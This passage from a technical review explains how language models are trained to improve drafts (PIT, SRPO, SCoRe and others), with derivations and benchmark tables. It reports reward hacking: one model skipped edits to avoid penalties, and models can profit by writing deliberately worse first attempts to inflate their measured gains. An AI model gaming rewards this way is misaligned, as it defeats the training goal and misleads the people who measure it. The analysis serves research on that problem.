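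Subtracting two separate scores puts all four rows in the right order, so the gap model can still learn to do that under this loss. On one dataset, the gap model gave identical pairs negative values, which the paper interprets as a penalty for repeating the draft. But the gap model's zero point is arbitrary, like an ordinary reward model's. Training discourages copying because a real improvement gets a higher reward than a copy, whatever the sign of the copy's reward.

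The team tested the gap model on 128 held-out pairs from each of three datasets, alongside an ordinary reward model trained on the same data. The gap model agreed with the labels on 72.7% of summary pairs, against 68.8% for the ordinary model, and on 96.1% of synthetic instruction pairs, against 87.5%. On dialogue, both models scored 65.6%. The lead on summaries is five pairs and could easily be chance. The test was also easier for the gap model than reinforcement learning is, because the test compared the gaps in both orders and reinforcement learning uses only one.

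The team preferred a gap model to subtracting two ordinary scores because earlier research had found high scores unreliable and their differences noisy. The team also tried training the gap model to output fixed values of 1, 0.5 and 0, but this made the model about five points less accurate.

### The draft's score is a constant

When the policy doesn't read the reference, subtracting the reference's score leaves the best policy unchanged. One might expect this to change once the reference is in the input, since the reward now depends on something the model can see. It doesn't. For a given prompt and draft, r(x,y_ref) is the same number whatever the improver writes. If the gap is r(x,y) − r(x,y_ref), the best improver is therefore

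π*(y|x, y_ref) ∝ π₀(y|x, y_ref) · e^(r(x,y)/β)

The draft's score doesn't appear. An improver trained on the gap and one trained on the absolute reward have the same best answer to every draft. A poor draft leaves room for a larger gap than a good one, but the improver can't profit from this, because it doesn't choose its drafts. (If the model being trained also writes the draft, the score is no longer a constant, and the model may gain by writing a worse one.)

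A recent system shows the cancellation in practice. Huang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRefine*, train a model to edit a knowledge base, a store of facts that a second model consults to answer questions. The existing knowledge base is the draft. The reward, called Gain Beyond Draft, is

F1(answer after editing) − F1(answer before editing)

where F1 measures how many words an answer shares with the known correct one. The team trains with GRPO in groups of 16. All the attempts at a question start from the same draft, so the second term cancels if they also share the answer before editing. The updates are then the same as if the reward were simply the F1 score after editing.

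Early in training, the model began to judge more questions answerable from the existing knowledge base, which let it skip editing and avoid negative rewards. Huang and colleagues call this a kind of reward hacking. An absolute reward would have encouraged skipping just as much, because an unedited draft earns its own F1 score and a harmful edit earns less. The model later moved on to longer reasoning and better edits. With the two methods of looking up facts that most resembled training, the average F1 score across five question sets was 31.9 for the original knowledge bases, 35.5 after edits by the untrained 8-billion-parameter model and 36.7 after edits by the trained one, so reinforcement learning accounts for about a quarter of the gain.

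Dividing by the draft's performance has a similar effect. Wei, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *SuperCoder*, train a model to speed up assembly code, the low-level instructions that a compiler produces from a program. The model reads the original program and the compiler's output, and writes new assembly code. Its reward is 0 if the new code fails any test and otherwise

running time of the compiler's code ÷ running time of the new code

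For any one program, the ratio's numerator multiplies every reward by the same factor, which GRPO removes when it divides by the group's standard deviation. PPO doesn't divide by a group's standard deviation, so the ratio can still help by putting fast and slow programs on a common scale. The average speedups were nearly the same, 1.44 times with GRPO and 1.46 times with PPO.

### What a draft can still change

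A draft can make good answers much easier to find. Before training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that became SuperCoder passed all tests on 61.4% of programs, and its average speedup was 1.10, counting failures and slowdowns as 1. PPO raised these figures to 95.0% and 1.46. When Wei and colleagues withheld the draft, which was the compiler's code, and gave the trained model only the original C program, none of its output compiled. Training had always included the compiler's code, so this test doesn't show what a model trained without it could do. But the draft clearly helps, since copying it already earns a reward of 1 and the model can look for faster code by changing a program that works.

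Putting a reference response in the input can make a model much more likely to succeed. Suppose an answer has ten parts, and only a fully correct answer earns a reward. A model that gets each part right 80% of the time, independently, succeeds in 11% of its attempts. If the input includes a draft with nine correct parts, and the model preserves each correct part with probability 0.99 and repairs the wrong one with probability 0.5, it succeeds 46% of the time. In a group of eight attempts, the chance that all fail, which would leave GRPO with nothing to learn from, falls from 40% to under 1%. This benefit comes from the draft being in the input, so it would be the same with an absolute reward.

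Like a pairwise judge, the gap model may rank answers differently from the ordinary reward model if it has learned something other than subtraction. It might give the padded answer a gap of −1 over the plain one, where subtraction would give 7. The best rewrite could then depend on the draft in ways that no absolute score can reproduce. It is hard to tell whether PIT's gap model does this, because the paper doesn't report the natural test, which would be to train the same improver on the ordinary reward model's score.

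The third difference is the KL penalty. PIT's π₀ has already learned to turn worse answers into better ones, and the penalty keeps the improver close to that behaviour. Suppose π₀, after reading the plain answer, writes the better answer 80% of the time and the other two 10% each. With absolute rewards and β = 10, the best improver then writes the padded answer 17% of the time, and average true quality is 2.6. If π₀ gave all three answers equal probability, those figures would be 49% and 1.8. With β = 1, however, the improver writes the padded answer 98% of the time, so a good π₀ does little to prevent padding when the penalty is weak. And if labelers often preferred padded answers, fine-tuning would teach π₀ to add padding.

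### PIT's results

The PIT team ran its experiments on the Bison size of PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model. It used helpfulness dialogues, summaries of Reddit posts, and a synthetic set of instructions that each combine several requirements. It mainly compared PIT with Self-Refine, which Aman Madaan and colleagues published in 2023. Self-Refine needs no training. It prompts the model to criticise its draft, then prompts it again to rewrite the draft using the criticism. The PIT team applied Self-Refine to the same RLHF policy that wrote the drafts.

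GPT-4 judged 128 examples per comparison, and DeBERTa, a small reward model from an outside group, judged 1,000. The table gives the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses.

| Dataset | Comparison | GPT-4 | DeBERTa | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | PIT against the drafts | +28.1 | +14.0 | – |
| Dialogue | Self-Refine against the drafts | +43.8 | +8.9 | – |
| Dialogue | PIT against Self-Refine | −3.9 | +3.7 | +23.5 |
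| Summaries | PIT against the drafts | +20.3 | +7.2 | – |
| Instructions | PIT against the drafts | +33.6 | – | – |
| Instructions | Self-Refine against the drafts | +16.4 | – | – |
| Instructions | PIT against Self-Refine | +10.2 | – | – |

PIT improved on its drafts in every test. On dialogue, the automatic judges gave conflicting results on whether it was better than Self-Refine, and both margins are small enough to be chance, with a standard error of about 8 points for GPT-4 and about 3 for DeBERTa. The team therefore asked people to compare 170 pairs of responses. Two people rated each pair, and a response won only if both chose it. PIT won 80 pairs and lost 40.

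The paper attributes the disagreement to GPT-4's bias toward long, detailed answers, which Self-Refine tends to produce even when the details are off topic. DeBERTa may be biased toward PIT, since DeBERTa's training data included the preferences that PIT learned from. The human evaluation is the best evidence that PIT was better on this dataset, but the comparison used only one Self-Refine prompt, and other prompts might have given different results.

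The comparison also depended on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are. On dialogue, PIT did best at fairly low temperatures. Self-Refine improved at higher temperatures, because at low ones it tended to keep the whole draft and append details. With each method at its best temperature, PIT still led by 9.2 points when DeBERTa was the judge.

#### The two rounds of reinforcement learning

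PIT worked better with both of its training rounds, one on the dataset's responses and one on the RLHF policy's drafts, than with either alone. On dialogue, as scored by DeBERTa, full PIT beat the policy's drafts by 14.0 points, compared with 4.4 for an improver trained only on the dataset's responses and 0.2 for one trained only on the policy's drafts. These two versions lost to full PIT by 30.1 and 36.7 points in direct comparisons. Some of full PIT's lead may come from the additional training, since the other versions had only one round.

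The team's explanation is that the policy's drafts are too good to start with. They beat even the dataset's preferred responses by 54.7 points according to GPT-4 and 50.2 according to DeBERTa. But a high draft score alone can't be the obstacle, because with a subtractive gap it lowers every reward equally. The problem is more likely that the drafts were unlike the data the improver and the gap model were trained on. The improver was fine-tuned with only rejected responses as drafts, and the gap model was trained on pairs from the dataset. If the improver rarely produces a better rewrite, or the gap model can't recognise one, there is little to learn from. Practice on easier drafts could help the improver produce better rewrites, but it wouldn't help the gap model recognise them.

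#### Repeated improvement

The team also had PIT rewrite its own output, for five rounds in all. They used DeBERTa to compare the results and converted the comparisons into Elo scores, a chess rating scale on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

| Dataset | Draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 921 | 1033 | 1016 | 1018 | 1036 | 1025 |
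| Summaries | 900 | 1022 | 1049 | 1031 | 985 | 1013 |

Nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. The ranking of the later rounds changed when the team shuffled the comparisons, so the small differences between them mean little. Self-Refine scored between 982 and 1001 on dialogue, with its highest score in the first round.

A procedure that doesn't keep the best answer so far should be expected to plateau. Suppose the improver fixes a bad answer half the time but spoils a good one 20% of the time. If 20% of drafts are good, the share rises to 56% after one round, 67% after two and 70% after three. It levels off at about 71%, where the improver spoils as many answers as it fixes. PIT was also trained only on drafts from the dataset and the RLHF policy, so its own rewrites were a new kind of input. The paper suggests a third training round on such rewrites, but none was run.

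In one published example, a user asks how many terms a mayor can serve. PIT's first rewrite is about three times as long as the draft. It states three times that two terms is the norm and ends by wishing the user luck with their research. The second rewrite is identical to the first, and the next three differ from it by only a few words. The team suggests that an unchanged answer could be a signal to stop rewriting.

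More rounds can be worthwhile when each one brings new information. Wei and colleagues showed models the compiler errors, failed tests or running times of their previous attempts. Performance improved with more rounds, especially for the model trained with reinforcement learning.

### Training on drafts from other models

PIT trains on drafts from one policy, but an improver can be useful for many policies. In *Aligner*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an improver without reinforcement learning. They collected answers from several open models and had GPT-4, a Llama 2 model and human annotators correct them, leaving answers that were already good enough unchanged. The improver first learned to copy its draft and then to produce the corrections. The copying stage improved the final results, presumably because most of a good correction is copied from the draft.

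A single 7-billion-parameter Aligner then corrected the answers of eleven models, including GPT-4. On average, it raised their helpfulness by 21.9% and their harmlessness by 23.8%. But it sometimes made good drafts worse. On one set of harmful questions, the helpfulness of Llama 2 70B's answers fell by 6.6%. *Leveraging Importance Sampling to Detach Alignment Modules from Large Language Models* (2025) points out that such correctors make the user wait for a complete draft before seeing the first word of the answer, and that drafts unlike those in training can cause the corrector to make mistakes.

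A model trained by reinforcement learning to improve on drafts can still do well when the drafts are stronger than those it was trained on. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) trains AggLM, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, to write a final solution to a mathematics problem from eight drafts in its input. A frozen copy of the same Qwen3 model writes the drafts. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no comparison to the drafts. The table shows AggLM's accuracy on two 30-problem competitions, including when the drafts come from a model almost five times as large.

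| Competition | Size of the model writing drafts | Single draft | Majority vote | Untrained improver | AggLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 1.7 billion | 35.7 | 45.9 | 44.9 | 50.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 8 billion | 69.3 | 78.7 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| HMMT 2025 | 1.7 billion | 22.8 | 26.7 | 27.9 | 32.1 |
| HMMT 2025 | 8 billion | 46.0 | 56.4 | 57.6 | 60.7 |

Majority voting returns the most common answer among the eight drafts. Training let AggLM beat it in every case, though by only one point on the larger model's AIME drafts. Much of the improvement over a single draft comes from having eight drafts, since even the untrained improver scores far higher than a single draft.

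The mix of drafts mattered about as much as it did in PIT. Zhao and colleagues call a set of drafts hard if its most common answer is wrong. Training only on hard sets gave 46.1% on AIME 2025, barely above the untrained model's 44.9%. Training on every available set, with 2.7 easy sets for each hard one, gave 46.7%. Training on one easy set for every two hard ones gave 50.0%. The model seldom earns a reward when it trains only on hard sets, and on easy sets it can usually earn one by copying the most common answer.

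AggLM shows that an improver can learn well without a gap term in its reward, as the constant-score argument predicts. *Seeing is Improving* (2026), which trains a model to revise text layouts after viewing the rendered result, found that rewarding gains did worse than rewarding only the outcome. The gain-based scheme, which measured each revision against the best earlier round, stopped helping after 250 steps, and performance even declined. The outcome reward produced steady improvement until the end of training. However, the gain-based scheme also included length penalties and rules about when to stop, so the comparison with earlier rounds may not have caused the worse result.

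### Training one model to answer and to refine

A separate improver adds a model to run, and a model trained only to answer may be poor at revising. Madaan, Didolkar and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, found that current models show anchoring, a tendency to stick to what earlier attempts contain. To counter this, they have the model write several drafts in parallel, condense them into a short summary and write the next answer from that summary. Mixing ordinary reinforcement learning with training on this whole procedure improved results on the AIME by about 5%.

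Several teams now train a single model both to answer prompts directly and to combine candidate solutions. *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models* (2025) mixes ordinary prompts with prompts that also contain candidate solutions from a frozen copy of the model. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) uses candidates from the current policy, so the policy learns to write useful drafts as well as to combine them. Training covers one round of combining, and the model repeats the step when answering users.

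*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) introduces GOLF, a method in which the model rewrites its own failed answers. The policy first writes a group of answers to a prompt. The training program puts the failed answers into a second prompt, together with critiques from a judge or a checker, and the policy writes a group of rewrites from it. If every answer in the first group failed but some rewrite succeeded, the program swaps one successful rewrite into the first group, so that the policy learns to produce that answer from the original prompt alone. A variant of GRPO then updates the policy on both groups, computing the advantages separately for each group.

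On open-ended requests, GOLF uses references in both the policy's input and the judge's comparison. The input contains the policy's own failed drafts, while an answer counts as a success if the judge prefers it to a response from GPT-4o. The policy doesn't read GPT-4o's response, which affects training only through this comparison.

The team measured refinement with RefineBench, on which a revised answer passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist. The model revises its first answer either unaided or with the checklist. The table gives average pass rates for Llama 3.1 8B in biology, chemistry and law.

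| Training | Unaided | With the checklist |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 31.8% |
| GRPO | 24.3% | 42.8% |
| GOLF | 28.4% | 57.1% |

Ordinary GRPO improved refinement on average but made it worse in law, where the pass rate fell from 23.9% to 22.2% unaided and from 49.3% to 45.1% with the checklist. GOLF's unaided lead over GRPO is uncertain because the test is small. The biology scores are consistent with a set of only 22 problems, in which case GOLF solved one more than GRPO. GOLF's lead with the checklist is much larger, which makes sense because its training included rewriting responses after critiques.

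Training the model to refine answers also improved its first answers. The Llama model averaged 50.2 on the open-ended benchmarks with GOLF, compared with 39.9 with GRPO and the same pairwise reward. Qwen3-8B averaged 69.3 with GOLF and 67.0 with GRPO. On AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B scored 41.7% with GOLF and 38.0% with GRPO.

The critiques explain a good part of this. On open-ended tasks, leaving them out lowered the average score by 18.9%, while showing only one failed answer instead of several lowered it by 12.2%. A much larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the critiques for these tasks, and in mathematics the critic could also see the correct answer. GOLF's policy therefore learned from information GRPO's policy never received. GOLF matched GRPO's final score on AlpacaEval in fewer than half as many steps, but each of its steps also generates critiques and a second group of answers, so the saving in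 computation is smaller.

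## Learning to improve an answer directly from preference pairs

PIT used a gap reward model and two rounds of reinforcement learning to train its improver. *Self-Improving Robust Preference Optimization* (Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) replaced both with a regression on stored preference pairs. Its method, SRPO, trains one language model both to answer a prompt and to improve on a given answer. *SRPO* (2026) describes an unrelated method with the same acronym, Self-Reflective Policy Optimization.

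### DPO and IPO

SRPO builds on two earlier methods that also learn directly from preference pairs. Rafael Rafailov and colleagues published the better-known one, direct preference optimization (DPO), in 2023. It starts from the exact solution to the RLHF objective, in which the best policy is proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). Solving this for the reward gives

r(x,y) = β · ρ(y) + a constant for the prompt, where ρ(y) = log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

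The log-ratio ρ(y) measures how much more likely the policy is than the frozen model to write y. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β · [ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l)])

DPO adjusts the policy to maximize the probability of the labelers' choices under this formula. The policy's own probabilities replace a reward model.

Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also published in 2023, maximises the average probability of beating an answer from the dataset, minus the KL penalty. It doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry formula. In practice it trains ρ(y_w) − ρ(y_l) towards 1/(2β). IPO's loss on a pair is lowest at that value, whereas DPO's keeps falling as the difference grows.

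Both methods are offline, meaning the model learns from stored answers and writes nothing during training. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) describes this as easier and cheaper than reinforcement learning, but warns that stored answers may not contain the mistakes the model itself makes. Several studies cited in *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) suggest that training on the model's current answers often works better. Some teams still choose DPO because it is cheaper. *OffSeeker* (2026), for example, uses it to train a research agent on about 21,000 preference pairs.

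### A game between a generator and an improver

DPO and IPO train a policy that reads only the prompt. SRPO adds an improver, π†(y'|x,y), which reads the prompt and a draft y and writes a new answer y'. The policy that writes the draft, π(y|x), is the generator. The two play a game over one quantity:

min over π, max over π† of the average of P(y' beats y) − β · KL(π† ‖ π₀) + β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here P is the probability that a labeler prefers y' to y. The improver is trained to raise P by improving on the draft, and the generator is trained to lower it by writing drafts that are hard to improve. Both are also trained with a KL penalty.

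Games like this usually require alternating updates to two models, which can be unstable. SRPO avoids the alternation because both players' best policies have exact formulas.

### From the game to a regression

For any one draft, the improver faces the ordinary KL-penalised objective with the win probability as its reward. Its best policy is therefore

π†(y'|x,y) = π₀(y'|x,y) · e^(P(y' beats y)/β) / Z(x,y)

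where Z(x,y) is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. To remove this incomputable sum, write ρ†(y'|y) for the improver's log-ratio, log(π†(y'|x,y)/π₀(y'|x,y)), and take logarithms:

P(y' beats y) = β · ρ†(y'|y) + β · log Z(x,y)

Now suppose the improver copies the draft. An answer beats itself with probability one half, so

½ = β · ρ†(y|y) + β · log Z(x,y)

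Subtracting the second equation from the first eliminates Z:

P(y' beats y) − ½ = β · [ρ†(y'|y) − ρ†(y|y)]

The right-hand side can be computed from the two models' probabilities. Training minimises the squared difference between the two sides, with P set to 1 if the labeler preferred y' and 0 otherwise. Single choices are enough because squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average of its targets, and the average of these 0s and 1s is the probability that y' is preferred.

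Each preference pair is used to train the improver in two ways. The improver learns to favour the better answer over a copy of the draft when the draft is the worse answer, and to favour a copy over the worse answer when the draft is the better one.

The generator's formula follows from the same equations. Once the improver plays its best policy, its gain on a draft, net of its KL penalty, is β · log Z(x,y). The generator's best policy is then

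π(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) / Z(x,y) ∝ π₀(y|x) · e^(ρ†(y|y))

It raises the probability of an answer most when the improver has learned to leave that answer alone. Combining the formulas for both players gives a second equation to fit:

P(y' beats y) − ½ = (β/2) · [ρ†(y'|y) − ρ†(y|y') + ρ(y') − ρ(y)]

SRPO's full loss gives weight α to the improver's equation and 1 − α to the joint one. It yields the solution of the game only when α is strictly between 0 and 1, although the paper's theorem includes both endpoints. At α = 1, the loss doesn't contain the generator. At α = 0, any generator, even one that favours the worst answers, can be matched with an improver that satisfies the joint equation for every pair, so the loss doesn't determine the generator.

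### One model in two roles

Choi and colleagues used the same model to write the first summary and to revise it, changing only the prompt. For the first summary, they gave the model a Reddit post and asked for a precise and concise summary. For the revision, they added the previous summary under the label "example summary" and repeated the request. They didn't tell the model in the prompt to improve on the example, so it has to learn from training what to do with it.

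Because the roles share all their parameters, learning to revise can also change the first answer. This effect seems to have mattered more than the generator's part of the game. The improver's loss alone (α = 1) nearly matched the best results, while the joint loss alone (α = 0) did worse. Combining the two losses helped somewhat, especially on a type of text absent from the training data.

### Win rates that depend on the opponents

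The paper's main theoretical argument for SRPO concerns the mix of answers in the dataset. It uses three answers with these probabilities of beating one another:

| | Against the first | Against the second | Against the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Second answer | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Third answer | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The third answer beats each of the others. If all three are equally common as opponents, it also has the highest average win rate. But if the second answer makes up 70% of opponents and the other two make up 15% each, the first answer has the highest average win rate, because it beats the second answer 99% of the time.

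IPO maximises this average, so the answer it makes most likely changes too. The table shows the exact solutions for β = 0.1 and a frozen model that gives every answer equal probability.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average win rate, equal mix | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.65 |
| Average win rate, 70% second | 0.81 | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| IPO's policy, equal mix | 37% | 1% | 62% |
| IPO's policy, 70% second | 74% | 1% | 25% |
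| SRPO's generator, either mix | 13% | 1% | 87% |

SRPO's solution stays the same because its formulas never average over the dataset's answers. The improver's formula uses the probability that an answer beats one particular draft, and the generator's formula depends on the improver. The dataset determines how often each pair appears in training, but these frequencies don't affect the solution if the model can fit every pair exactly.

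Choi and colleagues tested this by sampling 10,000 pairs from each mix and training with β = 1. DPO and IPO switched from the third answer to the first, while SRPO stayed with the third. They used only the joint loss, which doesn't determine the generator, so SRPO's result also depended on where the optimiser started.

The example works because its preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. The third answer beats the first 70% of the time, and the first beats the second 99% of the time. Under the formula, the third would beat the second 99.6% of the time, but it does so only 75% of the time. If the formula held, every mix of opponents would give the same ranking. DPO's solution wouldn't depend on the mix, and IPO's would change only in how strongly it favoured the better answers.

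### What this independence requires

SRPO's policy is independent of the mix of answers in the dataset only if the dataset covers every pair of answers, with enough labels to estimate each win probability. Real datasets contain a tiny fraction of possible answers, so the model has to generalise to the rest, and how it does so can depend on which answers the dataset contains. Even in the three-answer experiment, SRPO's policy differed slightly between the two datasets.

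The frozen model also has to be independent of the mix, because Z(x,y) is an average of e^(P(y' beats y)/β) over the opponents y' that the frozen model would write after reading y. Suppose it writes the second answer 70% of the time and the others 15% each, whatever draft it reads. With β = 1, SRPO's generator then makes the first answer 7% more likely than the third, the same reversal as in IPO. With β = 0.1, it makes the third answer 5.5 times as likely as the first, because a small β gives most of the weight to a draft's strongest opponent. A skewed dataset can therefore still influence SRPO if the frozen model learned from similar answers.

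### Results on summaries

For the main experiment, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 116,000 human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it on 93,000 preference pairs with SRPO, DPO or IPO. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with human-written ones on 1,024 test examples. Every model revised its own summaries up to five times.

On Reddit posts the three methods were fairly close, with SRPO's fourth revision scoring highest. On XSum, a set of news articles outside the preference training data, SRPO beat the human summaries 90% of the time after five revisions, about 15 points more often than DPO. In the conference version, Choi, Ahmadian and colleagues (2025) give the margin over DPO at each step: 10.5 points before any revision, 12.1 after one, 15.2 after five and 14.9 after six. So about two thirds of the final margin came from better first answers.

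Revising a DPO or IPO summary did not improve it, but neither method had trained the model to revise. The comparison shows that training for revision helps, but not that SRPO is the best way to do it.

SRPO's objective suggests why several rounds of rewriting might help. Suppose a draft has a Bradley-Terry score of 0, a good rewrite 4 and an excellent one 6. The good rewrite beats the draft 98.2% of the time and the excellent one beats it 99.8% of the time. With β = 0.1, the improver therefore multiplies the odds of the excellent rewrite over the good one by only 1.2. If the good rewrite becomes the next draft, the excellent one beats it 88% of the time, and the improver multiplies the odds of the excellent rewrite over a copy of the good one by 45.

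The 90% figure warrants caution for two reasons. First, SRPO's summaries sometimes run to two sentences and contain more detail than XSum's single-sentence human summaries, and the win rates are not corrected for length. Second, in one published example, SRPO correctly summarises an article about a council removing personal items from graves, but the summaries listed for DPO and IPO are both about Vicky Pryce taking speeding points for a former MP. Two models are unlikely to invent the same unrelated story, so someone probably matched those outputs with the wrong article. If the error is only in the printed example, it doesn't affect the results, but if it also affected the scoring, the baselines' win rates are too low.

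### Results on open-ended requests

In a second experiment, on a broader task, the team fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 53,000 chatbot conversations and trained it on 64,000 preference pairs whose answers came from various AI models. GPT-4o then judged its answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts against those of Meta's instruction-tuned version of the same model. After one revision, SRPO won 56% of comparisons, 6 points more than DPO and IPO. Without revision, it led them by 4 points.

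The team also compared SRPO directly with four other methods, including SimPO and RPO, two extensions of DPO. The table gives SRPO's win rates.

| Opponent | Neither revised | Both revised once |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 53.7% | 67.5% |
| IPO | 51.1% | 57.5% |
| RPO | 51.3% | 58.3% |
| SimPO | 63.1% | 74.9% |

With 500 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so SRPO's first answers were clearly better than SimPO's but not clearly better than those of the other methods. SRPO's lead was larger after revision, but again the models it was compared with had not been trained to revise.

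Further revisions lowered every method's win rate, including SRPO's, whereas summaries had kept improving for several rounds. As with PIT, the improver's own revisions were a new kind of draft for it, and they may differ more from the drafts it trained on when requests are open-ended than when the task is a short summary. The team also averaged log-probabilities over the tokens in each answer to control for length. SRPO's derivation uses the probability of the whole answer, so it doesn't strictly cover this version.

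### Later tests and a similar game

Cohere, the company that developed SRPO, is also its most prominent later user. Its *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a 111-billion-parameter model, compares SRPO with DPO, IPO and an older method, SLiC, for teaching the model to follow instructions. Cohere reports that SRPO did best across its evaluation tasks, but gives no scores. It used SRPO again in the final stage of training, alternating it with online reinforcement learning. It chose IPO for safety training.

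*Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) provides a more informative test. It uses nearly the same game as SRPO, which it does not cite. A Leader writes the draft and a Follower tries to beat it. The paper proves that this game has a unique solution for any preferences, including cyclic ones, if both KL penalties are positive and the frozen model gives every answer nonzero probability. Unlike SRPO, the method is online. One model writes both answers during training, and a preference model or a pairwise judge compares them.

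They first trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and compared it with two others trained from the same starting point. One used RLOO, and the other used Nash learning, a game in which the opponent doesn't see the draft. The preference model that guided training also judged the results. The Leader's answers were about as good as the Nash-trained model's, winning 50.3% of comparisons, so training against an improver gave no clear advantage in first answers. The Follower improved on the Leader's answers 60.5% of the time and on the Nash-trained model's answers just as often. When the RLOO model revised its own answers, the revision beat the original only 40.3% of the time.

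Pásztor and colleagues then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a separate 70-billion-parameter judge. The table shows length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, as judged by GPT-4, and accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 8.8 | 67.5 |
| DPO | 33.4 | 75.2 |
| Leader | 35.0 | 71.7 |
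| Follower | 44.6 | 61.9 |

The AI judge scored the Follower's revisions almost ten points higher than the Leader's drafts, but the revisions followed fewer instructions than even the original model's answers. The team suggests that the longer input is partly responsible, because the untrained model's IFEval accuracy also fell, to 59.9%, when it revised its answers. Training recovered only two of the lost points. An improver that learns only from comparisons can therefore write answers that judges prefer but that follow the user's instructions less well. SRPO's published tests would not have revealed this, because they relied on AI judges' preferences.

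*Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Synergistic Training-Inference Optimization* (2025) combines preference training with new data. In its method, ARIES, the model refines its own answers and a reward model helps select new preference pairs from them. With stored data alone, the model's length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score was 19.1 for first answers and 28.8 for refined ones. After two rounds with new pairs, the scores were 45.0 and 62.3. Those rounds also added more training and the reward model's judgements, so the model's new answers may account for only part of the gain.

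## Rewarding gains over the model's own first attempt

A model that revises its own drafts can increase its measured gain by making its first attempt worse. Whether training encourages this depends on how the reward for the revision affects the first attempt.

The best-known method of this kind is SCoRe, from Google DeepMind. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues used it to train two older Gemini models, 1.5 Flash on mathematics and 1.0 Pro on code (*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The model answers a problem and is then told that its solution might contain an error, which it should correct if so. It is not told whether its first answer was right. During training, a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if not.

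### Why training on corrections failed

The team first tried supervised training on text the model had generated. One method, STaR, trained on attempts in which the model had successfully corrected itself. The other trained on wrong answers paired with right answers to the same problems. The team also tried each method with added examples in which both answers were right. The table gives percentages of 500 test problems from MATH, a set of competition problems.

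| Training | First answer right | Second answer right | Wrong, then right | Right, then wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | 4.6 | 15.8 |
| STaR | 55.4 | 41.2 | 5.4 | 19.6 |
| STaR, with right-right examples | 53.6 | 54.0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| Pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 3.6 |
| Pairs, with right-right examples | 55.0 | 55.0 | 0 | 0 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 5.8 | 1.4 |

The untrained model did worse on its second attempt because it changed far more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. Where supervised training helped, it was mainly because the model learned to keep its first answers. In the most extreme case, no answer went from wrong to correct or from correct to wrong.

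The stored first answers were also a poor substitute for the model's current ones. As training on pairs continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of first answers from the original model, but worse at correcting its own current answers.

Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on its current answers. But when Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second attempt, both attempts improved and the gap between them didn't grow. The model can do well on the training problems either by learning to correct itself or by learning to answer well on the first attempt and then change nothing. It learned the second strategy, which doesn't help when its first answer to a new problem is wrong.

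### SCoRe's two stages

Write r₁ and r₂ for the rewards of the first and second answers. The first stage maximises

average of r₂ − β₂ · KL(first attempt)

where the KL penalty keeps the model's first answers close to those of the original model. In mathematics its weight was 0.1, ten times that of the ordinary KL penalty. The model therefore learns to write better second answers while its first answers stay much as they were.

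The second stage trains both attempts. The first answer earns r₁, and the second earns r₂ plus a bonus for progress:

r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁), with α = 10

On MATH, SCoRe's second answers were right 4.4 percentage points more often than its first. The paper's headline figure of 15.6 points compares this gain with the untrained model's 11.2-point drop between answers. Of those 15.6 points, 14.4 came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from correcting more wrong ones, although SCoRe also had fewer wrong answers to correct. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, SCoRe's accuracy rose from 52.4% to 64.6% between attempts, while the untrained model's rose from 53.7% to 56.7%.

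The team then removed parts of the method and measured accuracy on MATH again.

| Version | First attempt | Second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Full SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 |
| Without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 |
| Without the first stage | 59.2 | 61.4 |
| STaR in place of the second stage | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Trained on single attempts only | 61.8 | 59.4 |

The bonus raised second-attempt accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or nine problems out of 500. After two attempts, SCoRe scored 2.6 points higher than a model trained only on single attempts, which got 61.8% right the first time. A second attempt also takes more computation, but it helped even when the total was limited to 32 solutions per problem. Sampling 16 answers, correcting each once and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 7.4 for a majority vote among 32 independent answers. Beyond two attempts, accuracy rose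 slightly and then levelled off.

The recipe may need a fairly capable model to start with. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) reports that training collapsed on small models, and suggests that this happened because they had limited ability to correct themselves.

### When a worse first answer pays

Suppose the training program credits both attempts with their total reward. That total is

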